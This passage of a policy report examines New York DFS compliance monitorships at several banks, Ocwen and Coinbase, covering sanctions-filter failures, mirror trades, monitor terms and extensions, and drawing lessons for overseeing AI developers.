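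Under the code, the bank still paid the consultant and usually chose it, so the main source of pressure remained. Making that pressure visible was cheaper for DFS than hiring and managing reviewers itself. The equivalent for a reviewer at an AI developer would be to keep every draft of a safety evaluation and give the regulator access, so that nobody could secretly replace a warning with a reassurance.

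### What the second consultant found

The 2013 consent order required the bank to hire an independent consultant to review its New York money-laundering and sanctions controls. DFS approved the investigations firm Kroll, which reported to the agency regularly. The 2014 order let DFS extend Kroll's engagement by 18 months and made the bank move its US compliance programs to New York. Kroll would also test compliance programs abroad if they affected payments through New York. This wider remit proved useful, and Standard Chartered's monitor seems to have lacked it.

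Kroll arranged to visit the Singapore branch in April 2016. Shortly beforehand, the bank told Kroll about two faults there. Customers could type four lines about the person receiving a payment and put the country code on a fifth, but the bank's core system stored only four lines. When a customer filled all four, the system dropped the country code before the payment reached the sanctions filter. This had been happening since 2007. The country menu also left out North Korea, and the filter ignored the option "Country Not Found on List".

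The bank then checked other branches and found serious filtering problems in at least 31 more outside the United States. At the New York branch, the system converted country names into two-letter codes, but the bank had set the filter to ignore words of fewer than three letters. DFS alleged that, from 2013 until April 2016, the filter therefore never screened the country codes on wire transfers by the branch's individual customers, so it would not have flagged a payment marked "IR" for Iran. The filter also checked the list of sanctioned ships against the wrong field for a year, which affected about four million messages.

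The bank itself told Kroll much of this, usually just before Kroll would have found out anyway. It discovered a similar fault in Ho Chi Minh City in July 2016 but told Kroll only in December, days before a planned visit. The prospect of an inspection can evidently lead a company to disclose a fault, provided the company believes the inspectors will find it.

DFS alleged that the bank also lied to Kroll. The bank's internal auditors found in 2016 that a temporary repair was failing in several high-risk countries, including at six branches in China. Compliance officials told Kroll in January 2017 that they had tested the repair and it worked. According to DFS, a deputy general counsel then gave Kroll a false date for when he had learned of the audit. The bank dismissed its New York chief compliance officer in March, after Kroll described him as "virtually the lone consistent voice" in the bank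 for strong controls. In April it required a representative of its regulatory affairs office to attend any conversation between staff and Kroll about US rules.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and a company can have ordinary reasons for wanting a representative present when staff speak to an investigator. But the code of conduct would not have prevented what is alleged. It protects the consultant's judgment and its contact with the regulator, but Kroll also needed employees who could speak to it freely. A monitorship agreement should keep those protections and add private interviews and protection from dismissal for employees who cooperate.

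### The switch to a federal license

By autumn 2017 DFS and the bank were exchanging drafts of an order to extend Kroll's term significantly. DFS was also examining the bank and preparing to lower its supervisory rating. On October 30 the bank applied to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that licenses national banks, to convert its state branches into federal ones.

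The Wall Street Journal's *Mitsubishi UFJ Skirts New York Probe* (2017) bases its account on a letter from DFS to the OCC. On October 31, the bank told DFS about its application to the OCC. The next day, the OCC asked DFS for information about the branch by November 7. DFS asked for another week, but the OCC approved the application on November 7, and the bank made DFS's examiners leave the branch that day. On November 8, the bank also told Kroll to leave its Tokyo offices, where Kroll was gathering information. Kroll had been looking into a program that gave less scrutiny to some clients' repeat transactions in Chinese cities on the North Korean border.

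The bank said it wanted a single main supervisor, which was a plausible reason to switch. Its group included five state-licensed branches and two agencies, as well as a large national bank that the OCC already supervised. The OCC's *Conditional Approval #1182a* (2017) accepted this reasoning and noted that US policy favored simpler structures for foreign banks. The OCC also required the bank to sign a federal order within five business days, with terms based on the two DFS orders. It had attached a similar condition to another foreign branch's conversion in March. The acting comptroller, Keith Noreika, had once represented the bank's parent, but an OCC spokesman said he had recused himself.

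Efficiency explains the timing less well. A bank that only wanted a simpler structure could have waited for the examination to finish, and the OCC could have given DFS its extra week. DFS called the move regulatory arbitrage, which means changing supervisors to get easier treatment. The Wall Street Journal noted that regulators can gain or lose funding as they gain or lose banks, which gives them a reason to compete for banks.

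### The lawsuit and the settlement

On November 8 DFS issued an order claiming continued authority over the bank, and the bank sued the superintendent, Maria Vullo, in federal court the same day. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Bank Of Tokyo Mitsubishi Sues DFS*, the bank argued that the International Banking Act of 1978 lets a foreign bank convert a state branch into a federal one with the OCC's approval, and that after conversion only the OCC has "visitorial" powers over the branch, meaning the right to inspect and supervise it. Federal law would therefore preempt, or override, any attempt by DFS to do the same. The bank relied on *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that states may not significantly impair a national bank's exercise of its federal powers.

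DFS responded that the federal licenses were invalid because the OCC had acted arbitrarily in approving a $2.6 trillion institution in eight days without DFS's input. More narrowly, it argued that it could still punish violations committed before November 7, 2017, while the bank undoubtedly held a state license. Both consent orders had also settled DFS's claims only if the bank complied with them. DFS countersued for daily penalties and asked the court to confirm that it could bring its own proceeding against the bank over the same conduct.

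The narrower argument looks stronger. A new license changes who supervises a company from then on, and it would be odd if it also wiped out penalties for breaking earlier promises. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court had allowed states to sue national banks to enforce state law, but not to inspect the banks' records using their own subpoenas. DFS's countersuit fits that distinction fairly well, while its request to run its own proceeding would have been more open to challenge. Neither argument gave DFS an easy way to bring Kroll back into the bank, unless it could persuade a court to cancel the federal licenses.

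The two sides settled in June 2019, before any ruling on these points, and the bank, by then called MUFG Bank, paid $33 million. DFS dropped its claims and agreed not to challenge the federal licenses, and the bank dropped its lawsuit, according to MUFG (2019). Vullo's successor, Linda Lacewell, said the settlement "significantly reaffirms New York's authority", as Retail Banker International reported. That seems to overstate the result. DFS obtained money for conduct under the state license, but it gave up supervising the bank. The payment also seems small, since one violation at $25,000 a day, from the second consent order to the change of license, would have cost about $27 million, and DFS had alleged nine kinds of misconduct.

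Kroll's review ended when the bank dismissed the firm, and the findings became public mainly through DFS's court filing. The OCC took over supervision of the repairs under an order of November 9, 2017, that a spokesman called "substantively identical" to DFS's requirements. In February 2019, after a full examination, the OCC issued another order against the bank over its anti-money-laundering controls, citing deficiencies that dated back to June 2016 (OCC, 2019). That gives some support to DFS's view that the bank was far from finished with the repairs when it left DFS supervision. But the OCC announced that order fifteen months after the switch, whereas DFS had been ready to act in November 2017.

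The case also weakened DFS's threat to revoke other foreign banks' licenses, because it showed that another regulator could replace a license within eight days. BloombergQuint's *New York Bank Regulator Blasts OCC's Bid to Lure Foreign Banks* reports that a year later the new comptroller, Joseph Otting, was openly inviting foreign banks to switch, and that Vullo answered that no law-abiding institution would accept such an offer. AI developers have no state license to exchange, but Congress could remove them all from New York's reach at once by preempting state AI laws. A consent order could try to guard against this by requiring the company to keep its monitor after a change of regulator or law. The company would then be bound by its own promise, though a court might decide that federal law overrides that promise too.

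## Ocwen: a monitor whose findings changed how a company was run

Ocwen could not leave DFS's supervision as easily as Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ had. As a mortgage servicer rather than a bank, it needed licenses from individual states and had no federal banking license to switch to. A servicer collects monthly payments for whoever owns a loan, decides whether a struggling borrower gets easier terms, and forecloses if that fails. It earns fees for this work and can buy from other companies the right to service more loans.

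Ocwen grew by buying these servicing rights. It serviced about 350,000 loans at the end of 2009 and almost 2.9 million four years later, with unpaid balances of $465 billion, according to DFS's *Consent Order Pursuant to New York Banking Law § 44*, which Ocwen signed in December 2014. It had become the country's largest servicer of subprime loans, which lenders make to people with weak credit.

### From the 2011 agreement to the first monitor

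DFS worried early on that Ocwen was growing faster than it could manage. State examiners had found wrongful foreclosures and missing documents at Ocwen in 2010 and 2011. They also found serious weaknesses at Litton, a servicer that Ocwen was buying, where technology staff had falsified documents meant for the examiners. In September 2011, in connection with that purchase, Ocwen signed an agreement with DFS to keep enough capacity for the loans it took on, maintain accurate files and set up controls against improper foreclosures.

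DFS tested these promises in a targeted examination in June 2012, after complaints about Ocwen's practices. Ocwen had started some foreclosures without the 90-day warning that New York law requires, or without enough proof that it had the right to foreclose. It was also "dual tracking", which means pursuing a foreclosure while the borrower's request for easier terms is pending.

Ocwen was then trying to buy another servicer, Homeward, and servicing rights from Residential Capital. Lawsky would not approve the purchases until Ocwen had a monitor, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *New York Agreement Stalls Ocwen's Acquisitions* (2012). On December 5, 2012, Ocwen signed a consent order requiring a monitor for two years. Ocwen had 20 days to find a monitor acceptable to DFS, and the monitor had to report within 90 days, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New York State Demands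 Ocwen Revamp Its Servicing Practices*. Withholding approval is a milder threat than revoking a license, but it seems to have been enough to get Ocwen to accept a monitor.

DFS used this leverage too early. Ocwen completed the Homeward purchase that same month and the Residential Capital purchase in February 2013, but the monitor began work only in July. Ocwen's portfolio more than doubled during 2013. American Banker's *Ocwen to Get Compliance Monitor* estimated that Ocwen had roughly 40,000 loans in New York at the time of the order. Two years later, it had nearly 130,000 there. DFS would have kept more control by withholding its approval until it had read the monitor's first report.

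### Backdated letters and related companies

The monitor checked 478 New York loans on which Ocwen had foreclosed and found 1,358 violations, nearly three per loan. DFS opened its own investigation after the monitor started work, and the 2014 order combines both sets of findings.

For years, Ocwen had been sending borrowers letters with the wrong dates. When Ocwen denied a borrower easier terms, the borrower had 30 days from the date on the denial letter to appeal. Ocwen mailed many of these letters more than 30 days after that date, so the borrowers had lost the right to appeal before the letters arrived. Other borrowers received letters in which the deadline for paying to avoid foreclosure had passed months earlier.

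An Ocwen employee had noticed the problem and alerted the vice president of compliance. The company did nothing until the same employee raised it again five months later, and it still hadn't fully fixed the problem more than a year after the discovery. The monitor traced such errors to the patchwork of systems Ocwen had inherited from companies it bought. Staff managed the loans with more than 8,400 codes, including 50 for the same task of assigning a borrower a customer care representative.

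The conflicts of interest involved Ocwen's executive chairman, William Erbey, who also chaired four related public companies and was the largest individual shareholder in each. One of them, Altisource Portfolio Solutions, sold services to Ocwen. Erbey owned about 15% of Ocwen and close to 30% of Altisource, so if Ocwen overpaid Altisource by $100, his share of the loss would be about $15 and his share of the gain close to $30. Ocwen could also pass some of these charges on to borrowers and to the investors who owned the loans.

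DFS found that Erbey had taken part in approving several deals with the related companies. Hubzu, an Altisource auction site, hosted nearly all of Ocwen's auctions and in some cases charged Ocwen more than it charged other customers. The monitor discovered that one person was chief risk officer of both Ocwen and Altisource and reported to Erbey in both jobs. In its annual report for 2015, Ocwen said it had commissioned an outside study of Altisource's fees and believed they were broadly in line with the market, but even if they were, the people approving the fees had a reason not to check.

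### The 2014 order

Ocwen agreed to pay $150 million under the December 19, 2014 order. Of this, $100 million was a penalty that the state would spend on housing and foreclosure relief, and $50 million was for New York borrowers. Borrowers whose homes Ocwen had foreclosed on since January 2009 would get $10,000 each, and those whose foreclosures it had started but not completed would split the rest equally. Ocwen could not deduct the payment from its taxes or recover it from an insurer.

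Erbey had to resign from Ocwen and all four related companies by January 16, 2015. The order barred him from any role in them afterwards, even as a consultant, and barred Ocwen's directors and managers from giving him information that other shareholders didn't have. It did not require him to sell his shares. Ocwen also had to add two independent directors with no stake in the related companies, and could have no more than two executives on its board. It could no longer share officers or employees with those companies. Anyone at Ocwen who owned more than $200,000 of a related company's stock had to stay out of that company's larger deals with Ocwen.

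A new Operations Monitor would take over from the first one, called the Compliance Monitor, with a much larger role.

| | Compliance Monitor, 2012 order | Operations Monitor, 2014 order |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Ocwen finds one acceptable to DFS | DFS alone |
| Subjects | Staffing, policies, fees, account records, complaints, compliance with the law and the 2011 agreement | Also technology, the intake of new loans, risk management and contracts with other companies |
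| Board and managers | No stated role | The board consults the monitor on committees, on which decisions to leave to independent directors, and on whether to dismiss senior managers |
| New servicing rights | No stated role | Sets the benchmarks that Ocwen must meet before buying |
| Term | Two years | Two years, plus a third if Ocwen has not sufficiently met the benchmarks |

The Operations Monitor could see records and speak to staff, including those abroad, as events happened, and could ask about business decisions that management had not yet made. A monitor with this access can object to a deal with a related company before anyone signs it.

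Rudegeair and Dimri (2014), in *Ocwen executive chairman to step down in $150 million settlement*, reported that Ocwen's shares fell 23% on the morning of the announcement, having already lost about 61% that year. That morning's fall wiped more than $600 million off the company's value, about four times the settlement payment. Investors were apparently more worried about the other terms, which included a limit on growth.

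### How the growth limit worked

Ocwen could buy servicing rights again once it met the monitor's benchmarks and DFS gave its approval, which DFS could not "unreasonably" withhold. The benchmarks had to cover at least five subjects:

- a satisfactory compliance plan;
- a plan to fix record-keeping and letters to borrowers;
- reasonable fees, including those of related companies;
- an assessment of what could go wrong when Ocwen took on new loans;
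- a written plan for taking them on, with tests along the way.

These conditions addressed the cause of the problem fairly directly, because Ocwen had repeatedly added loans to systems that couldn't handle the loans already on them. The limit also left existing borrowers with their servicer. Revoking the license would have meant moving nearly 130,000 New York loans to other companies, and careless transfers were one of the things that had harmed borrowers.

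A ban on purchases puts more pressure on a servicer than on most companies, because its business shrinks as borrowers repay their loans. The figures below, in billions of dollars of unpaid balances, come from Ocwen's *Form 10-K/A* for 2016.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 398.7 | 251.0 |
| Added | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Sold | 87.6 | 3.7 |
| Transferred to other servicers | 17.2 | 9.4 |
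| Runoff, mainly repaid loans | 51.1 | 35.8 |
| End of year | 251.0 | 209.1 |

New business replaced less than a fifth of the runoff in each year, so Ocwen spread its fixed costs over fewer and fewer loans. The limit doesn't explain the whole decline, since Ocwen chose to make its large 2015 sales, partly to raise cash. But management took the limit seriously. In Ocwen's *Q4 2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), the chief executive, Ronald Faris, put ending the New York order first among seven priorities and said Ocwen had completed more than 170 of the monitor's benchmarks.

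Ocwen still could not buy mortgage servicing rights, because the order required it to meet the benchmarks and get DFS's approval, and DFS had not yet given that approval. Like Block, Ocwen had given up court review of its order, so it could not argue in court that DFS was being unreasonable. As with Standard Chartered's restrictions, the order set no deadline for DFS's decision.

Other states used different designs. In January 2015, California stopped Ocwen from acquiring servicing rights on loans in that state until the company could answer examiners' requests properly. The Mississippi Department of Banking and Consumer Finance (2017) agreed to a ban that ended on April 30, 2018, with some exceptions. A fixed end date gives a company certainty but also lets it wait out the ban without fixing much.

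New York's limit also covered servicing rights in other states, and DFS would have struggled to impose a nationwide limit without Ocwen's consent. A similar limit could stop an AI developer from releasing a more capable model until the developer's safeguards passed written tests. Its existing products would stay available, but competitors releasing newer models in the meantime would put pressure on it to pass.

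### The end of the monitorship

DFS ended the monitor's engagement after about two years. According to Ocwen's *Form 8-K* (2017), under an order of March 27, 2017, the engagement would end within three weeks, and DFS would decide whether to ease the growth limit after an examination it had already scheduled. Ocwen had to report on the improvements the monitor recommended in its final report. If Ocwen materially failed to do so, or if DFS found the company's operations materially deficient, DFS could make it hire an independent consultant.

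The monitor left on April 14. DFS could have added a third year if Ocwen had fallen short on the benchmarks, so its decision not to extend the term suggests it was fairly satisfied. But New York's growth limit was still in force when Ocwen filed its 2017 annual report in early 2018.

Other regulators were not satisfied. On April 20, six days after the monitor left, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Ocwen over its servicing system, its loan data and its foreclosures, in claims dating back to 2014. Regulators from 30 states and the District of Columbia took action the same day or shortly afterwards. Ocwen said in its *Form 10-K* for 2017 that it had valid defenses to the lawsuit. But to settle with most of the states, it agreed to plan its move off REALServicing, the software it used to manage its loans.

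DFS had therefore changed Ocwen's leadership much faster than its technology. Erbey left within a month of the 2014 order, and the new directors joined in January 2015. The monitor had reported inadequate computer systems by December 2014, but three years later Ocwen was still preparing to replace its main system. A monitor can find such a fault and press for repairs, but the company has to make them.

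### What the monitors cost

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of the New York monitor alone. Ocwen reported $177.5 million in outside monitoring costs from 2014 to 2017, but that total also includes the auditor California required and the monitoring under a 2013 national settlement. The total is more than the $150 million Ocwen paid under the 2014 order.

Ocwen's combined monitoring costs rose quickly after DFS appointed the restructuring firm Goldin Associates as Operations Monitor in March 2015. They were about $6 million in the second quarter of that year, $22.1 million in the fourth and $30 million in the first quarter of 2016, when Ocwen lost $111.2 million overall. The costs fell in the second half of 2016 but totaled $82 million for the year.

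Ocwen told investors that it had "limited ability to control, monitor or contest" the Operations Monitor's charges. The order required Ocwen to pay all "reasonable and necessary" costs but set no budget or cap. DFS did not pay the bills, so it had little financial reason to question them. A yearly budget and someone other than the monitor to settle fee disputes would have made the company's complaint easier to answer.

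### Did the monitor's scope grow too far?

Ocwen also complained in its filings that "certain regulators" had moved beyond licensing and examinations and were making demands about corporate governance and risk management. It didn't name DFS in that passage, but the description fits. The examination behind the 2012 order had dealt mostly with foreclosure notices, paperwork and the treatment of struggling borrowers. Two years later, a monitor paid by Ocwen was advising the board on its committees and on whether to dismiss senior managers.

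DFS's best reply is that the later problems came out of the original review. The 2012 order required the monitor to examine whether fees were fair, and anyone asking why a fee is high will want to know who receives it. The monitor's wider role also came from a second order, which set out new findings and which Ocwen signed, rather than from the monitor alone.

The backdated letters support this reply. The national settlement had its own monitor, the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight, which tested Ocwen against a fixed list of measures. Its *Ocwen Compliance Update* (2015) says that DFS raised the problem of the wrong dates in October 2014. The Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight (2015) reported that Ocwen and the national monitor then agreed to treat seven measures as failed because of those dates. The fixed tests had apparently not exposed the problem. In California alone, Ocwen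 later had to try again to reach 19,295 borrowers who had not answered its first message about the letters.

The findings therefore justify giving the monitor authority over technology, fees and related companies. They give weaker support for its role in decisions about senior managers, since the order's findings about individuals mainly concerned Erbey and the chief risk officer. DFS also had sole discretion to settle disputes about the scope of the monitor's authority. Requiring a written finding for each new subject would have let DFS follow the evidence while giving Ocwen something specific to contest.

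## Deutsche Bank: a monitorship repeatedly extended

Ocwen's monitor left after about two years. DFS also gave its anti-money-laundering monitor at Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, a term of up to two years, but that monitor was still there more than a year after the term should have ended. DFS supervises the bank's licensed New York branch and Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas, a New York state-chartered subsidiary that clears dollars.

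### Five orders, 2015 to 2020

The bank signed five consent orders with DFS in a little over five years and paid $1.58 billion in penalties.

| Date of order | Conduct | Penalty to DFS | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Manipulation of interest-rate benchmarks, 2005–2009 | $600 million | Monitor |
| November 2015 | Disguised payments for clients under US sanctions, 1999–2006 | $200 million | Monitor for one year |
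| January 2017 | Russian "mirror trades", 2011–2015 | $425 million | Monitor for up to two years |
| June 2018 | Misconduct in foreign exchange trading, 2007–2013 | $205 million | None known |
| July 2020 | Dealings with Jeffrey Epstein and two high-risk foreign banks | $150 million | No new one; more work for the 2017 monitor |

The first three rows draw mainly on DFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39, 44 and 44-a*, which the bank signed in January 2017. Zagaris gives the one-year term of the sanctions monitor. In the 2018 case, traders coordinated prices with competitors in chat rooms, according to Orrick's *NYDFS fines global banking firm $205 million for alleged FX violations* (2018), and misled customers, according to Hamblin's *NYDFS fines Deutsche Bank US$205 million over FX* (2018). None of the five orders is known to have used an independent consultant.

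DFS recruited the monitor required by its April 2015 order through an open competition. DFS's *Monitor Applications Being Accepted* (2015), published four days after the order, gave firms two weeks to apply. Each had to describe its experience in no more than ten pages and answer a questionnaire about its ties to the bank. This let DFS compare several candidates that the bank hadn't picked. The monitor required in January 2017 was the bank's sixth in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank Ends N.Y. Mirror-Trade Probe for $425 Million*.

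### How a mirror trade worked

A mirror trade used the stock market to turn rubles into dollars. Suppose a company in Moscow pays Deutsche Bank's office there 80 million rubles for Gazprom shares, worth about $2.5 million at 2013 exchange rates. The same day, a Cyprus company with the same owner sells the same number of shares at the same price through the bank's London branch. The bank's New York subsidiary clears the $2.5 million payment to the Cyprus company. Together, the two companies own as many Gazprom shares as they did that morning. Their owner has paid a little in fees but moved $2.5 million out of Russia without asking any bank for a transfer abroad.

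Offsetting trades can be legal, so a control would have had to detect that these made no economic sense. The customers often lost money on them and didn't care which shares they traded. When a trader told one customer's representative that no Sberbank shares were available, the representative switched to Gazprom at once. The companies on the two sides often had the same owners or managers, and some shared an address. The bank had no automated system for monitoring suspicious securities trades. It had a reporting tool that could have matched the two halves, but nobody had set the right filters. Moscow traders also entered the London half directly in London's books, without effective review there.

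Mirror trades moved more than $6 billion out of Russia, according to the *Final Notice* of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. At $2.5 million each, that would be about 2,400 trades. DFS's figure of more than $10 billion also includes trades whose matching half may have taken place at another institution.

One control, the transaction monitoring system in New York, worked, at least at first. In early 2014 it raised an alert that led staff to ask another European bank about one of the customers. The European bank had its own doubts and had already asked Deutsche Bank in London about the customer. The Moscow supervisor who oversaw the trades replied that there was no cause for concern. A company owned by his close relative later received $250,000 from one of the customers. The European bank passed his assurance on to New York, then noticed the contradiction and asked a senior compliance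 employee there to explain it. The employee never replied, and later blamed having "too many jobs".

Deutsche Bank's detection software worked in this case, unlike Standard Chartered's faulty rules, but people failed to follow up on the alert, so testing the software alone would have missed the problem. A monitor at an AI developer would also need to trace what staff did after a misuse filter raised an alert.

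### The terms of the 2017 monitorship

Under the January 2017 order, the monitor would review the bank's global anti-money-laundering program wherever it affected New York, including staffing, reporting lines and the corporate governance failures behind the mirror trades. The bank had to give the monitor access to relevant staff and records "wherever located", subject to applicable law. This was important because the scheme ran through Moscow and London.

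The monitor would write a report with recommendations. The bank had 45 days to object to any of them in writing, and DFS would then decide, in consultation with the monitor, whether the bank had to adopt them. If it did not object, the bank had 60 days to submit a plan to fix the problems. The monitor would oversee the work and send progress reports and a final report to DFS and the bank.

This is a sensible procedure for settling disagreements, but it has no test for when the program is good enough. The order also has no fee terms, so it is unclear whether the bank paid by the month, by the hour or for each stage of the work.

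### Who extended it, and under which clause

Levine, who signed the 2017 order for DFS, dates the extensions to 2017 and 2019 but doesn't identify the clause behind either.

The 2017 extension was most likely the January order. The monitor required in November 2015 had a one-year term and already covered the bank's global money-laundering and sanctions controls. The new order called for much the same review, except for sanctions, for up to two more years. It also allowed DFS to consider giving the work to one of the two monitors already at the bank. If this is the extension Levine means, DFS and the bank agreed to it in a published settlement based on new findings.

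In 2019 DFS seems to have taken the initiative alone. Hill (2019) reported in *NY Regulator Looks To Extend Deutsche Bank Monitorship* that by June DFS was not yet satisfied with the bank's progress on money-laundering controls and was moving to keep the monitor longer. DFS had extended Standard Chartered's monitorship through consent orders, but it doesn't appear to have published one for this extension.

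The 2017 order let DFS extend the term at its sole discretion, but only "if Deutsche Bank fails to cooperate". Slow progress is not obviously a failure to cooperate, since a bank can answer every question promptly and still have poor software. DFS (2020) later praised the bank's "ongoing cooperation with the independent monitor" in the order on Epstein and the foreign banks. DFS may have read the clause broadly, or the bank may have agreed to keep the monitor. The bank had good reason to agree, because DFS was then investigating its dealings with those former clients and would decide the penalty.

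The condition was weak in any case because Deutsche Bank, like Ocwen, had given up court review, so only DFS could enforce it. A limit on extensions would protect a company better if someone other than the regulator could rule on it.

Under the July 2020 order, DFS could now extend the monitor's scope or term "in its sole regulatory discretion" for the failures the order covered, whether or not the bank cooperated. Most of these failures were old. The bank had cleared more than $267 billion for the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank between 2007 and 2015, even though its own staff had given the branch the highest possible risk score in 2010. It had also cleared more than $618 billion for FBME, a bank operating in Cyprus and Tanzania, before dropping it in 2014. DFS told the existing monitor to deal with these failures within its current timetable and did not plan a further extension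 at that point.

The last public mention of the monitor dates from soon after the FinCEN Files, a leak of banks' suspicious activity reports in September 2020. Byrne's *Legal monitors tell Deutsche to quit Russia* retells a Wall Street Journal report about two lawyers from Jenner & Block who had been monitoring the bank for New York since 2017. No end date seems to be public. Jenner & Block's *Monitorship Practice* lists a monitorship of a large financial institution under three consent orders, covering money laundering and sanctions. That would fit Deutsche Bank, but the firm doesn't name its client.

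### Was the extra time justified?

A regulator that can extend a monitorship at will keeps a company from waiting out the term. By 2019 there was plenty of evidence that Deutsche Bank hadn't finished fixing its controls. In August 2018 the bank admitted that its anti-money-laundering processes were still inefficient and that it had found more shortcomings in identifying clients, according to DW's *Deutsche Bank under closer scrutiny*. The German regulator BaFin appointed its own monitor that September. BaFin's *Deutsche Bank AG* (2019) then widened this monitor's mandate to cover the bank's services to other banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found insufficient progress in a series of examinations from 2018 onward. None of these sources had a stake in the DFS monitor's fees, so DFS was probably right that the work was unfinished.

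It is harder to show that keeping the monitor put much pressure on the bank. At Standard Chartered and Ocwen, DFS had tied restrictions on the companies' business to the required fixes. The 2017 order had no such restriction, so another year mainly meant more fees and staff time for Deutsche Bank. These were probably small compared with the $1 billion that, according to Byrne, the bank had announced for fighting financial crime.

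The repairs did not speed up much in the following years either. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist*, issued in July 2023, acknowledged only that the bank had recently made "some progress." The Federal Reserve fined the bank $186 million, including $140 million for violating federal orders from 2015 and 2017. It also told the bank to ensure its existing detection scenarios worked as intended, more than six years after DFS had ordered a monitor to review the program. If the DFS monitor had left by then, it left before the bank met the Federal Reserve's standard.

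As at Standard Chartered, a monitor with no exit test may have had little reason to finish. DFS decided whether to extend the monitorship, but it must have learned much of what it knew about the bank's progress from the monitor. The monitor could therefore have influenced how long the job lasted.

The one piece of the monitor's advice that leaked doesn't fit this suspicion very well. The two lawyers told senior executives that better controls would not offset the risk from certain Russian clients, and that the bank should leave Russia. According to the *Kyiv Post*'s account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, executives wanted to expand there instead. A firm trying to prolong its work could more easily have recommended more controls, which it could then spend years reviewing. This is thin evidence, since it is one leak from more than three years of work. The lawyers could only make recommendations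 and report to DFS, so they couldn't make the bank leave.

Other regulators and prosecutors also extended their monitors' terms at Deutsche Bank. BaFin extended its monitor's mandate to October 2024 and threatened to fine the bank before reportedly withdrawing the monitor, according to AML Intelligence's *German regulator withdraws AML monitor from Deutsche Bank*. Federal prosecutors had a monitor at the bank under a 2015 agreement about interest-rate benchmarks. In 2022 they found that the bank had broken a later agreement by reporting some allegations too late, and the bank agreed to keep the monitor until February 2023, as Willkie's *Deutsche Bank discloses extension of monitorship and terms of its DPA* (2022) explains.

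When several authorities with different monitors all need more time, the bank itself is the most likely cause. The Federal Reserve's complaints included the bank's poor progress in "facilitating independent third-party reviews" under the federal orders. A bank that was slow to help those reviewers may well have been slow with others. The number of reviewers could also have added to the delay, since the same compliance staff presumably had to answer many of them.

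Slow repairs at the bank therefore explain the 2019 extension better than a monitor's wish to keep its job. But they don't justify leaving out a test for when the monitorship should end. The federal prosecutors gave their monitor extra time to certify that the bank had put certain controls in place, which at least gave both sides a defined task to finish.

### Judging a monitor whose reports are secret

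The monitor's reports would settle much of this, but New York's banking law lets DFS keep them confidential. In February 2017, David Scantling used the public-records site MuckRock to ask DFS for the April 2015 monitor's engagement letters and reports (Scantling 2017, *Deutsche Bank*). None of those reports appears to be public. Outsiders also don't know how many recommendations the 2017 monitor made, how many the bank carried out or disputed, what the work cost, or whether the monitor itself asked for more time.

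Without this information, it is difficult to reconcile two regulators' published accounts of the same operations. In 2020 DFS gave "substantial weight" to the bank's cooperation and continuing repairs, and cited the money and staff the bank had committed. The Federal Reserve later said the bank had made insufficient progress since 2018. Both may be right, because a bank can spend heavily on repairs that don't yet work. The monitor would have been well placed to tell DFS which repairs worked.

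Another monitor at the same bank left a better public record. In October 2016 a federal court appointed Paul Atkins to help fix the bank's reporting of swaps, a type of financial contract, at the request of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. According to the CFTC (2020), the court suspended the bank's deadline for answering the agency's lawsuit for more than two years while Atkins worked, and its final order recorded that he had made numerous recommendations and that the bank had carried them out. His subject was much narrower than a global anti-money-laundering program, which made it easier to say when the work was done. But the order shows that a regulator can publish the outcome of a monitorship without publishing the monitor's reports.

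There are good reasons to keep the full reports secret. They could show money launderers which payments a bank fails to check, and a report on an AI developer could show attackers how to get around its safeguards. The number of recommendations, the number completed and the reason for each extension would reveal much less. If DFS had published this information for Deutsche Bank, outsiders could have seen whether the bank was leaving old recommendations unfinished or the monitor kept adding new ones.

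## Coinbase: a monitor for a fast-growing technology company

Unlike Deutsche Bank, which was slow to repair its controls, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made repairs, but its business outgrew them. In February 2022, almost eleven months before it announced a penalty, DFS had Coinbase sign an agreement to take on a monitor. DFS's consent order, *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (January 2023), describes how the case reached that point.

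DFS had licensed Coinbase in January 2017 to conduct virtual currency business and transmit money. By the time of the order, the exchange had more than 100 million users worldwide, and DFS compared its customer base and assets with those of a large bank.

### A monitor before any public order

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | DFS begins an examination covering July 2018 to December 2019 |
| September 2020 | DFS sends its findings to Coinbase's leadership and requires an independent consultant |
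| February 2021 | The consultant reports, and Coinbase adopts a repair plan |
| During 2021 | DFS opens an enforcement investigation |
| February 10, 2022 | DFS and Coinbase sign a memorandum of understanding that requires a monitor |
| April 2022 | The monitor starts work |
| August 2022 | The monitor reports to DFS |
| January 2023 | DFS and Coinbase settle |

The examination covered the period to December 2019, just before Coinbase began to grow rapidly. In May 2021, three months after the consultant's report, 15 times as many customers signed up as in January 2020. By November, monthly transactions were 25 times their January 2020 level, so the consultant had in effect advised a much smaller company. At the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions, many of them months old. More than 14,000 customers were also waiting for the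 enhanced checks that financial companies must carry out on high-risk accounts.

DFS required Coinbase to hire a monitor before its investigation had finished. Under a memorandum of February 2022, which left any penalty for later, DFS would select the monitor, who would assess the compliance program and help fix it. DFS later called this an "extraordinary step", according to Compliance Chief 360's *Coinbase Settles with NYDFS for $100M for 'Significant' Compliance Failures*. It had previously tried to install a monitor at Standard Chartered before a settlement, but through a public order that also threatened the bank's license.

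Coinbase had good reasons to sign the memorandum. DFS controlled its licenses, was still investigating it and would decide the penalty. Ignoring the memorandum would probably have been a new violation. When DFS set the penalty, it counted Coinbase's willingness to sign in the company's favor. In return, DFS had a monitor at work about nine months before the settlement, when the backlog was most urgent.

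The drawback is that outsiders know little about the monitor's powers, because the detailed terms were in the memorandum and the monitor's engagement letter, which the consent order kept in force but didn't reproduce. The order doesn't show which records the monitor could demand or how the monitor charged for its work. An AI regulator that used a memorandum in this way could publish those terms and still keep the monitor's findings confidential.

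### Why more reviewers would not have been enough

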